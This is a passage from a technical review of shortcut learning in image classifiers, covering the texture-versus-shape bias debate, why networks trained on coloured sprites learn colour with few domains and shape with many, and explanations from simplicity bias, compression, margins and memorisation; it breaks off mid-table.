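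The same problem affects any penalty that depends only on the network's outputs for the training images. A colour table and a shape rule can produce identical outputs for all of these images, and so receive the same penalty. Shi and colleagues' gradient matching method compares weight updates instead, and these can differ between two networks with the same outputs. This may be why it worked on the sprites with far fewer domains than ERM needed.

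On Colored MNIST, gradient matching did not improve on ERM, with a DomainBed average of 51.6% against 52.0%. This may be partly because Shi and colleagues followed DomainBed's recommendation and chose settings using held-out data from the training domains. With the two original training domains, a network that follows colour scores about 85% on such data and one that follows the digit about 75%, so this method would reject the better, digit-following network even if training had produced it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most gains over ERM on Colored MNIST disappear when researchers do not use the test domain to choose settings. In the sprite experiment, both kinds of network score 100% on held-out training data, so this method would not favour colour.

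## Texture bias, and whether it justifies a colour test

Shi and colleagues expected networks to learn the colours of the sprites because earlier researchers had reported a texture bias in image classifiers. When an object's surface pattern suggests one answer and its shape another, these classifiers usually classify by the pattern. That finding concerns fur, feathers and elephant skin in photographs, whereas a sprite has a flat tint and no surface pattern. Other researchers have also disputed the finding since 2025.

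### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The test pictures combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

The researchers made these pictures by style transfer, which keeps the main outlines of one image but repaints it in the colours and patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and the textures from 48 images of surfaces such as fur, or of many copies of an object, such as rows of bottles. Both sets covered the same 16 everyday categories, and all four networks classified every source picture correctly. The researchers made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category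 with a texture category, for a total of 1,280. The two categories match in 80 of these images and conflict in the other 1,200.

The score is called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images for which the network predicts the shape category, and $n_{\text{texture}}$ is the number for which it predicts the texture category. The score excludes images for which it predicts neither. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard CNN, that predicted the shape category for 11.7% of the images, the texture category for 48.4%, and neither for the remaining 39.9%. Its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%.

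In the original experiment, shape bias was 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Ten people who saw each picture for a fraction of a second scored 95.9%. Another ten still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues asked them to ignore the shape and name the texture.

The researchers had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, which remove texture altogether. The networks did much worse than people on both, but these pictures look unlike anything in ImageNet, so the errors could have come from unfamiliarity. Conflict images look more like natural photographs. The CdSprites-N test deals with the same problem by using only colours from training.

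### Where the bias comes from

A network can label most ImageNet images without using the overall shape of objects. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier called BagNet that processes small square patches one at a time. It scores how strongly each patch supports each category, then averages the scores over the image, ignoring where the patches are. With 17 × 17 pixel patches, in images 224 pixels wide, BagNet had the correct category among its top five predictions for 80.5% of images, about as often as AlexNet. With 33 × 33 pixel patches, it did so for 87.6%. A normal ResNet-50, which can use the whole image, reaches 92.9%.

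On ImageNet, then, local detail predicts the label almost as well as everything else in the picture, much as colour predicts it as well as shape does in the sprites. But local detail can include shape as well as texture. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, for example. They recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the people holding it up for the camera, which are a spurious feature like the grass behind a cow.

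Geirhos and colleagues made texture uninformative about an image's category by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% when trained on the ordinary ones. ResNet-50 can therefore learn either cue, depending largely on its training data.

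Hermann and colleagues found another cause in a routine step of training. Most training programs show the network a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. A small crop of a cat contains fur but not the outline of the cat. When they always cropped from the centre instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then kept random cropping but altered the training images in several ways, adding one change after another:

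| Training of ResNet-50 (changes accumulate) | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger alterations, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

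The final network classifies by shape more often than by texture, but its ordinary accuracy is 5.5 percentage points lower. Texture is a useful cue on ImageNet itself, so a network that uses it less classifies fewer images correctly.

Shape is not inherently hard for these networks either. Hermann and colleagues trained some of them directly on pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, and the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Even a network with a strong texture bias retains a good deal of shape information. A simple classifier trained on one of the last layers of ResNet-50 identified the shapes in the conflict images with 66.2% accuracy, where chance is 6.25%. The supervised sprite network retained much less, probably because colour alone was enough to label every sprite, while texture alone is not enough to label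 every photograph.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict test is skewed towards finding a texture bias in networks and a shape bias in people. A "bottle texture" made from rows of bottles also contains the outlines and colours of bottles. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background, so it covers more of the picture than the object does. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have biased them towards shape.

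Their own test weakens one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes such as eyes and wheels. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

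| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance.

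This departs less from the earlier work than the title suggests. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the pieces of the object were in the wrong places, which fits with the success of BagNets. Both results suggest that small details matter more to such a network than overall form. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count a detail such as a beak as texture or as shape.

More seriously, the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured the images and found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

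Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this. They describe each image by a fixed set of measurements that does not depend on any of the tested networks, and calculate how well these measurements separate the categories. This separability, $J$, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a treatment is then

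$$\text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{treated}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

If separability falls from 4 to 3, for instance, the damage is 0.25. They blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape, each at many strengths, and compared treatments that did similar damage. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, so on this comparison the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

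The correction also has a weakness, because blurring softens edges as well as surfaces. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a typical blur preserved 66% of the shape, while their smoothing filter preserved 80%. The CNNs may therefore have lost some accuracy under blurring because local shape was missing. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the treatments, networks, images and measurements they used.

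### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Other critics accept the idea of a conflict test but object to the images and the scoring. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. A higher shape bias may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at recognising texture. The paper also objects to limiting the answers to a few categories, because a network whose first choice is "rabbit" may get credit for "cat" when "rabbit" is not on the list.

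Their replacement test uses separate images for the two cues, with ten categories that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture. A network's score on each image is 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct label among all its possible answers, so a correct label ranked second scores 1/2. The network's texture preference is its average score on the texture images divided by the sum of its average scores on the texture and shape images. For a ResNet-50 this was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict images.

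The original measure can be defended against some of these criticisms. The ratio is uninformative only when researchers report it alone. Hermann and colleagues also reported its two components, which show that their best network named the shape more than three times as often as the standard network did. The limited list of answers does not seem to have created the texture bias. According to Kim and colleagues, CNNs on average named the shape in 20% of the conflict images and the texture in 30% with the limited list, but 4% and 21% with all labels allowed. A single network with these averages would have a shape bias of 40% with the limited list and only 16% with all labels. The figure of 0.49 depends on how hard the designers made each set of pictures, and no picture in the new test forces a choice between cues.

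Jiang and colleagues defend the measure on more general grounds. A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, whereas a suppression test shows how much it needs each cue in ordinary pictures. A network could need local shape for most photographs and still follow texture when the two clash.

The human result looks more open to doubt than the network results. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in pictures from both tests. On the conflict images, agreement between participants was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect. People who cannot tell what a texture is meant to be must go largely by shape, so the 95.9% may overstate how strongly people favour shape when both cues are equally clear.

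A high shape bias also does not guarantee that a network uses the overall form of an object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so guessing among the nine categories would succeed on about one pair in 81. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Training on repainted pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Across 86 models, the correlation between shape bias and this score was 0.64.

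### Newer vision and vision-language models

The early results came from CNNs trained on ImageNet labels. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and can combine information from distant patches at every layer. Some learn from images paired with text, as CLIP does, and others from images alone.

These models generally make more use of shape. In the suppression test, CLIP came closest to the human profile. On the anagrams, SigLIP, which, like CLIP, is trained on pictures and text, scored 77.8%. A transformer of the same size and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but trained on labels, scored 23.6%. A version of DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone, scored 61.1%. The gap between SigLIP and the label-trained transformer suggests that training matters more here than architecture, although Doshi and colleagues did not vary the training data and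 objective separately.

The results on the conflict images are less clear. Kim and colleagues found a statistically significant shape preference in all three DINOv2 models they tested, but in only one of three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. On their own test, all six models significantly favoured shape. Texture bias is therefore not a general property of current image models, whichever side is right about the older CNNs.

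### From texture to colour

Even a firmly established texture bias would only weakly support the prediction that networks will learn the colours of sprites. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, which a flat tint only just fits. But Burgert and colleagues use the word for repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and treat colour as a separate cue.

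Colour contributes little to classifying the photographs used in this debate. In Burgert and colleagues' test, the basic ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy without colour. Jiang and colleagues found that converting images to greyscale did less harm than blurring or warping them for all ten models examined. When Burgert and colleagues removed both shape and texture, leaving only colour, accuracy nearly collapsed. Geirhos and colleagues also cite work by Ritter and colleagues in which CNNs, like children, gave more weight to shape than to colour, though they note contrary evidence.

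A network may still rely on colour when colour is a good cue. Cars and cats come in many colours, so colour predicts ImageNet categories poorly, but it predicts the sprites' labels perfectly. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on medical images, where colour often carries diagnostic information, and found that removing colour reduced accuracy substantially on most of the datasets. Distorting the colours during training, as Hermann and colleagues did, would be an obvious remedy for the sprites, but on such medical images it could destroy some of the diagnostic information.

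Colour resembles texture in that a network can read both from a small part of the image. A single pixel inside a sprite is enough to identify its colour. But the shapes in CdSprites-N are fairly local too. A square has corners and an oval has none, so a small patch containing a corner can be enough to tell them apart. The sprites therefore do not test whether a network can recognise an object's overall form, which is where older CNNs seem to be weakest.

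### When several cues are equally good

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested colour directly in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, also using dSprites. They coloured the sprites and built a training set with three labels in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. For example, label 1 might go with small red squares, label 2 with medium green ovals and label 3 with large blue hearts, each at its own range of angles.

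The test set also contained all the other combinations. Suppose a trained network sees a small blue oval. An answer of 1 means it has followed size, 2 means shape, and 3 means colour. The researchers scored the same network once for each cue, counting an answer as correct if it agreed with that cue. A network that follows colour alone scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the others, because the cues are independent in the test.

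They trained three very different kinds of network (a fully connected one, a small CNN called ResNet20 and a vision transformer), with ten random starting points each. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer were at chance for every other cue, while ResNet20 was also influenced somewhat by size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was left out of the predictive cues, the networks mostly followed size rather than shape.

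The ranking matches a rough measure of how complex each cue is. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn to name each property with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They also disturbed the weights of networks that already followed shape, then retrained them on the ambiguous data. The larger the disturbance, the more the retrained networks followed colour.

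Photographs of faces gave a less extreme result. When ethnicity, gender and age were equally predictive, the networks tended to rely most on ethnicity and least on age, but no single cue dominated. Scimeca and colleagues connect the reliance on ethnicity with skin colour, though their labels do not separate skin colour from other facial features.

The feature that is easiest to learn does not always take up the largest share of a network's representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained CNNs to report an object's colour, texture and shape together. Colour was the easiest to learn, and shape was the slowest. Colour also accounted for most of the variation in the representations of plain CNNs, but in ResNets shape did. This complicates any simple ranking of cues. It does not contradict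 the sprite results, because these networks had to learn shape to do their task, whereas a network trained on CdSprites-N does not need to learn shape once it has learned the colours.

### The sprites as a conflict test

The CdSprites-N test is a cue-conflict test because the network must classify each clashing sprite, such as a pink oval, by either its colour or its shape. A network's shape bias is its accuracy on these sprites. For ERM, this is about 0% with 20 training domains and about 90% with 40.

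Most of the objections to the photographic version do not apply here. The score includes every answer, the labels are the ones the network was trained on, and the background contains neither cue. Both cues are also easy to recognise, since a network trained with gradient matching classified the shapes almost perfectly. The cues are still unbalanced, because colour fills the whole sprite while shape shows only at the edge, but the same is true of most real objects.

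The ERM result was measured directly, so it holds whether or not CNNs have a texture bias. The texture research only gave a reason to expect it. The debate matters more for predicting where else ERM might fail. Tissue scans whose tint depends on the hospital's staining method are more like the sprites than holiday photographs are, because networks trained on medical images often depend on colour.

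The work by Scimeca and colleagues is a better foundation for the sprite test, but it covers only the simplest case, where each label in the training data has a single colour, as in CdSprites-N with one domain. ERM learned shape at 40 domains, so colour is evidently not the easier cue at every number of domains.

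## Why a network learns colours when domains are few and shape when they are many

Every new domain adds two entries to the colour table, while a shape rule such as "corners mean square" stays the same length. If training tends to find the simplest rule that fits the data, it should find the colour table with few domains and the shape rule with many. This is the most natural explanation of why ERM fails on the sprites with 20 domains and succeeds with 40. It assumes that networks prefer simple rules strongly enough to ignore shape entirely, and that extra colours make the colour rule harder in a way that affects training.

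### Simplicity bias

The word "simple" needs a definition that does not depend on what networks learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure simplicity by counting the straight pieces in a decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs of one class from inputs of the other. The fewer pieces a boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from a feature alone, the simpler the feature is. Their simplest feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one piece is enough. In a "k-slab" feature, the two classes occupy k alternating bands along a line, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces.

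In one dataset, every example had one single-cut feature and 49 five-slab features, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the single-cut feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once did not change the predictions. The same held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a wide network still ignored the slabs when there were 249 of them. When the researchers removed the single-cut feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

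Image networks behaved the same way. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck, and trained four standard architectures to tell the two kinds of picture apart. All four used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Another of their datasets, which is closer to the situation in CdSprites-N, had one five-slab feature and many seven-slab features. Networks relied entirely on the five-slab feature, although they had ignored five-slab features when a single-cut feature was available. Whether a network uses a feature therefore depends on which other features are available, and changing one feature can make a network switch to another.

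Colour becomes more complex in this way as N grows. Suppose the 2N colours lie in a row by hue and alternate between squares and ovals. Colour is then a 2N-slab feature, and a boundary based on it needs 9 pieces at N = 5, 39 at N = 20 and 79 at N = 40. Nobody has counted the pieces that a boundary based on shape would need, but adding colours does not change that number. Once colour needs more pieces than shape, the network should learn shape instead. The switch should be fairly sudden, because the preference in these experiments was close to all-or-nothing.

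The slab experiments stop at seven bands, so applying their results to 40 or 80 colours is a long extrapolation. Shah and colleagues note that gradient-based training is known to fail on features of this type when k is large. At N = 40, the alternating colour rule may therefore be so hard to learn that the network learns shape instead.

### One cut through colour space

The simplest colour rule is a single threshold, such as "redder than a certain value means square". A palette could allow such a rule by chance, with a probability that can be calculated.

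Each colour is a point in three dimensions, with coordinates for red, green and blue. Suppose that every colour gets the label "square" or "oval" by the toss of a coin. A single cut works if some plane has all the square colours on one side and all the oval colours on the other. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 counts the labellings for which such a plane exists. In the version that *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives, the number for m points in n dimensions is at most

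$$2\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m-1}{i}$$

The count is exact if the points are in general position, which here means that no four colours lie in one plane. Otherwise it is lower (*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, 2026).

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds one point (here, a colour) at a time. A plane can separate some labellings of the existing colours. For each of these labellings, if a separating plane can pass exactly through the new colour, tilting it slightly puts that colour on either side, so both labels work. Otherwise, only one label works. Each new colour therefore doubles the number of possible labellings but, once there are more than a few colours, less than doubles the number of separable ones.

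With n = 3 and m = 2N, the results are:

| Domains (N) | Colours | Separable labellings | All labellings | Chance of a single cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 4 | 8 | 128 | 256 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 260 | 1,024 | 25% |
| 10 | 20 | 2,320 | 1,048,576 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 40 | 19,840 | 1.1 trillion | 0.000002% |

These figures are approximate for CdSprites-N because each of its domains has one square colour and one oval colour. Coin tosses can produce lopsided labellings, such as nine square colours and one oval colour, which are easier to separate, so the true chances are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

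At N = 10, Shi and colleagues report a test accuracy of 50.0% for ERM, with no variation between runs. A single plane through colour space would separate the squares' colours from the ovals' in only about one random palette in 450 there, and in about one in 55 million at N = 20, where ERM still fails. Unless the palette was far from random, the networks must have learned a non-linear colour rule that divides colour space into several regions. A single plane could separate a palette of warm squares and cool ovals, but the same plane would also work at N = 40, where ERM learned shape.

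A preference for linear features therefore does not fully explain the result. Between N = 10 and N = 20, ERM learned a complicated colour rule instead of shape, so the explanation must also cover why it learned one non-linear rule rather than another.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that people can mean when they call a feature "easy". Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In CdSprites-N, colour and shape are both 100% predictive at every N, so if the number of domains changes which one a network uses, it must do so by changing their availability.

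Their main experiments use artificial data with two hidden features, each of which agrees with the label a set percentage of the time. The researchers spread both features over 100 input numbers and made one feature more available than the other by multiplying its contribution by a larger factor. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, since some reliance on a less accurate feature can be justified when it adds information.

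When both features were 90% accurate, networks relied more on the one with the larger factor. If the factor was large enough, they relied more on that feature even when it was less accurate than the other. The bias increased with depth and was much smaller in networks without non-linear units.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for the direction of the bias in a very wide network with one hidden layer. A linear network has no bias towards the more available feature. For a network of ReLU units (the usual type, which replace negative values with zero), the approximate result is that it is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if

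$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

where $a$ is the multiplying factor and $\mu$ is a measure of predictivity. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to $\mu$ = 1.28 and an accuracy of 85% to $\mu$ = 1.04. By this rule, a factor about 24% larger is enough to outweigh the five-point difference in accuracy. The result gives only the direction of the preference, and its derivation replaces the true ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation, so the figure of 24% is rough.

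In images, a feature's availability depends on properties such as size and colour. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object even when that object was the less accurate predictor. Networks they trained on pictures of birds against land or water relied on the background far more than its accuracy justified, but less so when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

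In the sprites, colour fills the same area at N = 40 as at N = 5, so its availability in this sense does not fall. But the distance between colours with opposite labels shrinks as the palette fills up, so colour is still easy to detect but harder to map to a label. Hermann and colleagues varied something similar by passing a feature through layers of random non-linear functions before it reached the network. The bias grew when only the rival feature passed through these layers. Adding colours to the palette instead makes the spurious feature harder to decode, which should favour shape.

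### The cost of a rule in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the comparison of two rules into a calculation. They treat learning as a problem of compression. Imagine sending somebody the labels of n images that they already have. You could send a rule and then correct its mistakes. The total cost is

$$\text{cost} = L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

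where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule $p$, and the sum is the number of bits needed to send the labels once the receiver has the rule. A label to which the rule gives probability 1 costs nothing, and a label to which it gives probability 1/2 costs one bit. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total cost. (Marty and colleagues write N for the number of examples. Here it is n, because N is the number of domains.)

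They tested this on a version of Colored MNIST with two environments. In the first setting, the digit predicts the label perfectly and colour predicts it with 75% accuracy, because three-quarters of the images come from an environment where red means a high digit and the rest from one where it means a low digit. Encoding the labels takes 0.81 bits per label with a colour rule and none with a digit rule. If describing the digit rule itself takes, say, 2,000 bits more, it gives the shorter total description after 2,000 / 0.81 ≈ 2,500 examples. If colour were 90% accurate, the colour rule would need only 0.47 bits per label, and the digit rule would need about 4,300 examples to give the shorter description. In the experiment, networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on the digit when it was large.

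More data had the opposite effect in the second setting. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit predicted the label with only 85% accuracy, and made the two environments equally large, so colour alone did not help predict the label. They also put a watermark, a column of black and white pixels, at the edge of each image. Each environment had its own 50 watermarks. A network that memorises all 100 can identify which environment an image comes from, and the colour then gives the label exactly.

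In this setting, the digit rule needs 0.61 bits per label, while the watermark rule needs none but takes many bits to describe. Networks relied on the digit when the training set was medium-sized and switched to the watermarks when it was large. A network trained on the larger set would therefore have done worse in a new environment with new watermarks.

Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Part of this agreement follows from how they measured $L(p)$. They trained the same kind of network on data where only one feature was informative, and added up its excess errors on new examples until it had learned that feature. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are present. This is a useful result, but it does not show that networks compress data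 optimally. The evidence comes from a small fully connected network on one family of images.

For the sprites, the calculation becomes simpler. The colour table and the shape rule both label every training image correctly, so the second term is zero for both, and the number of images has no effect on the choice. Only the length of the rules matters. If an entry in the colour table costs b bits and the shape rule costs S bits, the two are equal when

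$$2N \times b = S$$

A switch between N = 20 and N = 40 would mean that the shape rule takes as many bits as 40 to 80 colour entries. This restates the result without testing the explanation, because some value of S would fit any threshold. Each colour entry may also take more bits as N rises, because the colours are closer together and harder to tell apart.

In the dSprites experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, a network needed about 1,200 weights to classify three colours and 17,600 to classify three shapes. If the number of weights needed for colour grew in proportion to the number of colours, it would match the number needed for three shapes at 44 colours, or N = 22. This independent estimate agrees with the result from Shi and colleagues, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the networks were different and nobody has checked whether the growth is proportional.

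Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn. A network that already has detectors for edges and corners might then switch to shape with far fewer than 40 domains, whereas Shi and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

### Where the preference comes from

The ERM objective contains no term for the length of a rule, so the preference for short rules must come from the network or from how gradient descent trains it. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, point to the network. They gave networks random weights and, without training them, measured how complicated their functions were. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple, smoothly varying functions. Networks with other units, such as sine or tanh, could compute much more complicated ones, especially when the weights were large.

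This difference also affected which cue a network learned. Teney and colleagues placed a band of colour next to handwritten digits and trained networks to predict a number proportional to both the digit and the intensity of the colour. With tanh, Gaussian and sine units, they could adjust the preferred complexity by multiplying the input to each unit by a constant. Networks with small constants relied on the colour. Reliance on the digit peaked at a medium constant and fell at larger ones.

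On this account, the threshold of 20 to 40 domains depends partly on the architecture, so changing the type of unit should shift it. But the complexity of random networks is unlikely to explain everything. Teney and colleagues found that depth had almost no effect on this complexity in ReLU networks, while Hermann and colleagues found a stronger shortcut bias in deeper ones.

### Margins and training time

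Nagarajan and colleagues offer a rival explanation that does not assume colour is simpler than shape. They study tasks where the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly and a linear classifier can use it, while the spurious feature takes only two values and is sometimes wrong. Simplicity does not explain why classifiers still use the spurious feature in these tasks. They attribute this to two properties of the training data.

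One reason a network relies on a spurious cue such as colour is known as geometric skew. Among the linear classifiers that fit the data, gradient descent gradually approaches the one with the widest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. This classifier also needs the smallest weights to achieve a fixed margin. On real images, the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of examples, perhaps because a larger sample contains more difficult cases. Suppose that most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier can use the background for this majority and the animal's shape only for the few exceptions, which takes much smaller weights than using shape for every image.

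Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to classify all the examples by shape. If the spurious feature is either −1 or +1, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on it satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

At r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then changes the classifier's score by at least 1.2, so a cow classified correctly on grass with a margin of 1 would be misclassified. If r is close to 1, the upper limit on the weight is close to 0 and the background has almost no effect on the score.

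The other property, statistical skew, concerns training time. At the start of training, every example has about the same influence. If the background agrees with the label in 90% of cases, the first steps increase the background's weight in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later steps correct this, but they get smaller as the loss falls. The background's influence relative to shape shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving what remains after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

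To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one whose spurious feature agreed with the label and one whose spurious feature disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates do not move the maximum-margin boundary, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature.

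The theorems do not apply directly to CdSprites-N, which has more than two colours and no exceptions to its colour table, but their ideas suggest why more domains could help. If the colours are random, the gap between the average square colour and the average oval colour shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it is about 2.8 times smaller at N = 40 than at N = 5. Early in training, the push towards any one colour direction weakens as ERM averages over more domains, while the push towards shape does not. More domains also crowd the colours together, which leaves smaller margins for a boundary between them.

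Neither explanation covers all the evidence. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can follow a single-cut feature even when a three-slab feature has a much wider margin, so margins alone do not determine which feature a network learns. Nagarajan and colleagues used their tasks to show that simplicity alone does not determine it either, and concluded that classifiers fail in several ways, even on the simplest tasks. For the sprites, the length of the colour rule still seems the better explanation, because there are no exceptions to the rule to form a minority and shape is not a linear feature of the pixels.

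### Memorising colours and memorising images

Shi and colleagues write that a network can "memorize" the colours when N is small. "Memorize" more often means storing individual training examples, which is a different failure.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, show how memorisation can keep a classifier reliant on a spurious cue. In their training data, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples and is five times as strong as the core feature, which always agrees with the label. When the inputs contain only these two features, the classifier learns the spurious one first, then shifts to the core feature because it cannot fit the remaining 10%. When each input also contains its own random noise, the classifier uses that noise to memorise the exceptions, so its training loss reaches zero and it never has to learn the core feature. Bayat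 and colleagues prove that a linear classifier in this second situation follows the spurious feature on new examples, under certain conditions on the size of the data and the strength of the features.

Something similar probably happened in one experiment by Shah and colleagues. They gave networks a single-cut feature with 95% accuracy and several seven-slab features with 100% accuracy. The networks used only the less accurate feature and scored about 95% on test data, but 98% to 100% on training data. They must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new examples.

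A single entry in a colour table, such as "pink means square", covers every pink sprite in the training data, including sprites held back for validation. Measuring self-influence can help distinguish this kind of rule from memorisation. Self-influence is the probability that a network gives to an example's correct label after training with that example, minus the probability after training without it. Bayat and colleagues estimated it for pictures of birds and found higher values for birds on the "wrong" background, a sign that ERM had memorised them. Self-influence would be close to zero for a pink square among thousands of others.

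The distinction affects which remedies can work. Bayat and colleagues propose a training method that gives more weight to examples that a network misclassifies when they are held out. On CdSprites-N, a colour table makes no such mistakes, so the method would have no examples to give more weight to.

It may also explain why exceptions to the colour rule were enough to make supervised networks learn shape in the later sprite experiment by Shi, Torr and colleagues. Sprites are clean images with almost no individual detail, so a network has little it could use to memorise the exceptions. Photographs have a great deal of such detail, so a few pictures of cows on sand might not have the same effect.

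Memorising colours becomes the same as memorising individual images when domains are very small. If each domain contained one square and one oval, every colour would identify a single image, so a colour table would be a list of memorised examples.

### How to separate the explanations

The published CdSprites-N curve cannot show whether rule length, average colour or the spacing of colours causes the switch, because all three change with N. They can be separated by keeping N = 40 and changing only which of the 80 colours belong to squares. Suppose that the colours are evenly spaced around a colour wheel, and compare three arrangements:

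| Arrangement of labels | Boundaries on the wheel | Gap between average square and oval colours | Closest colours with opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks of 40 | 2 | Large | 4.5 degrees apart |
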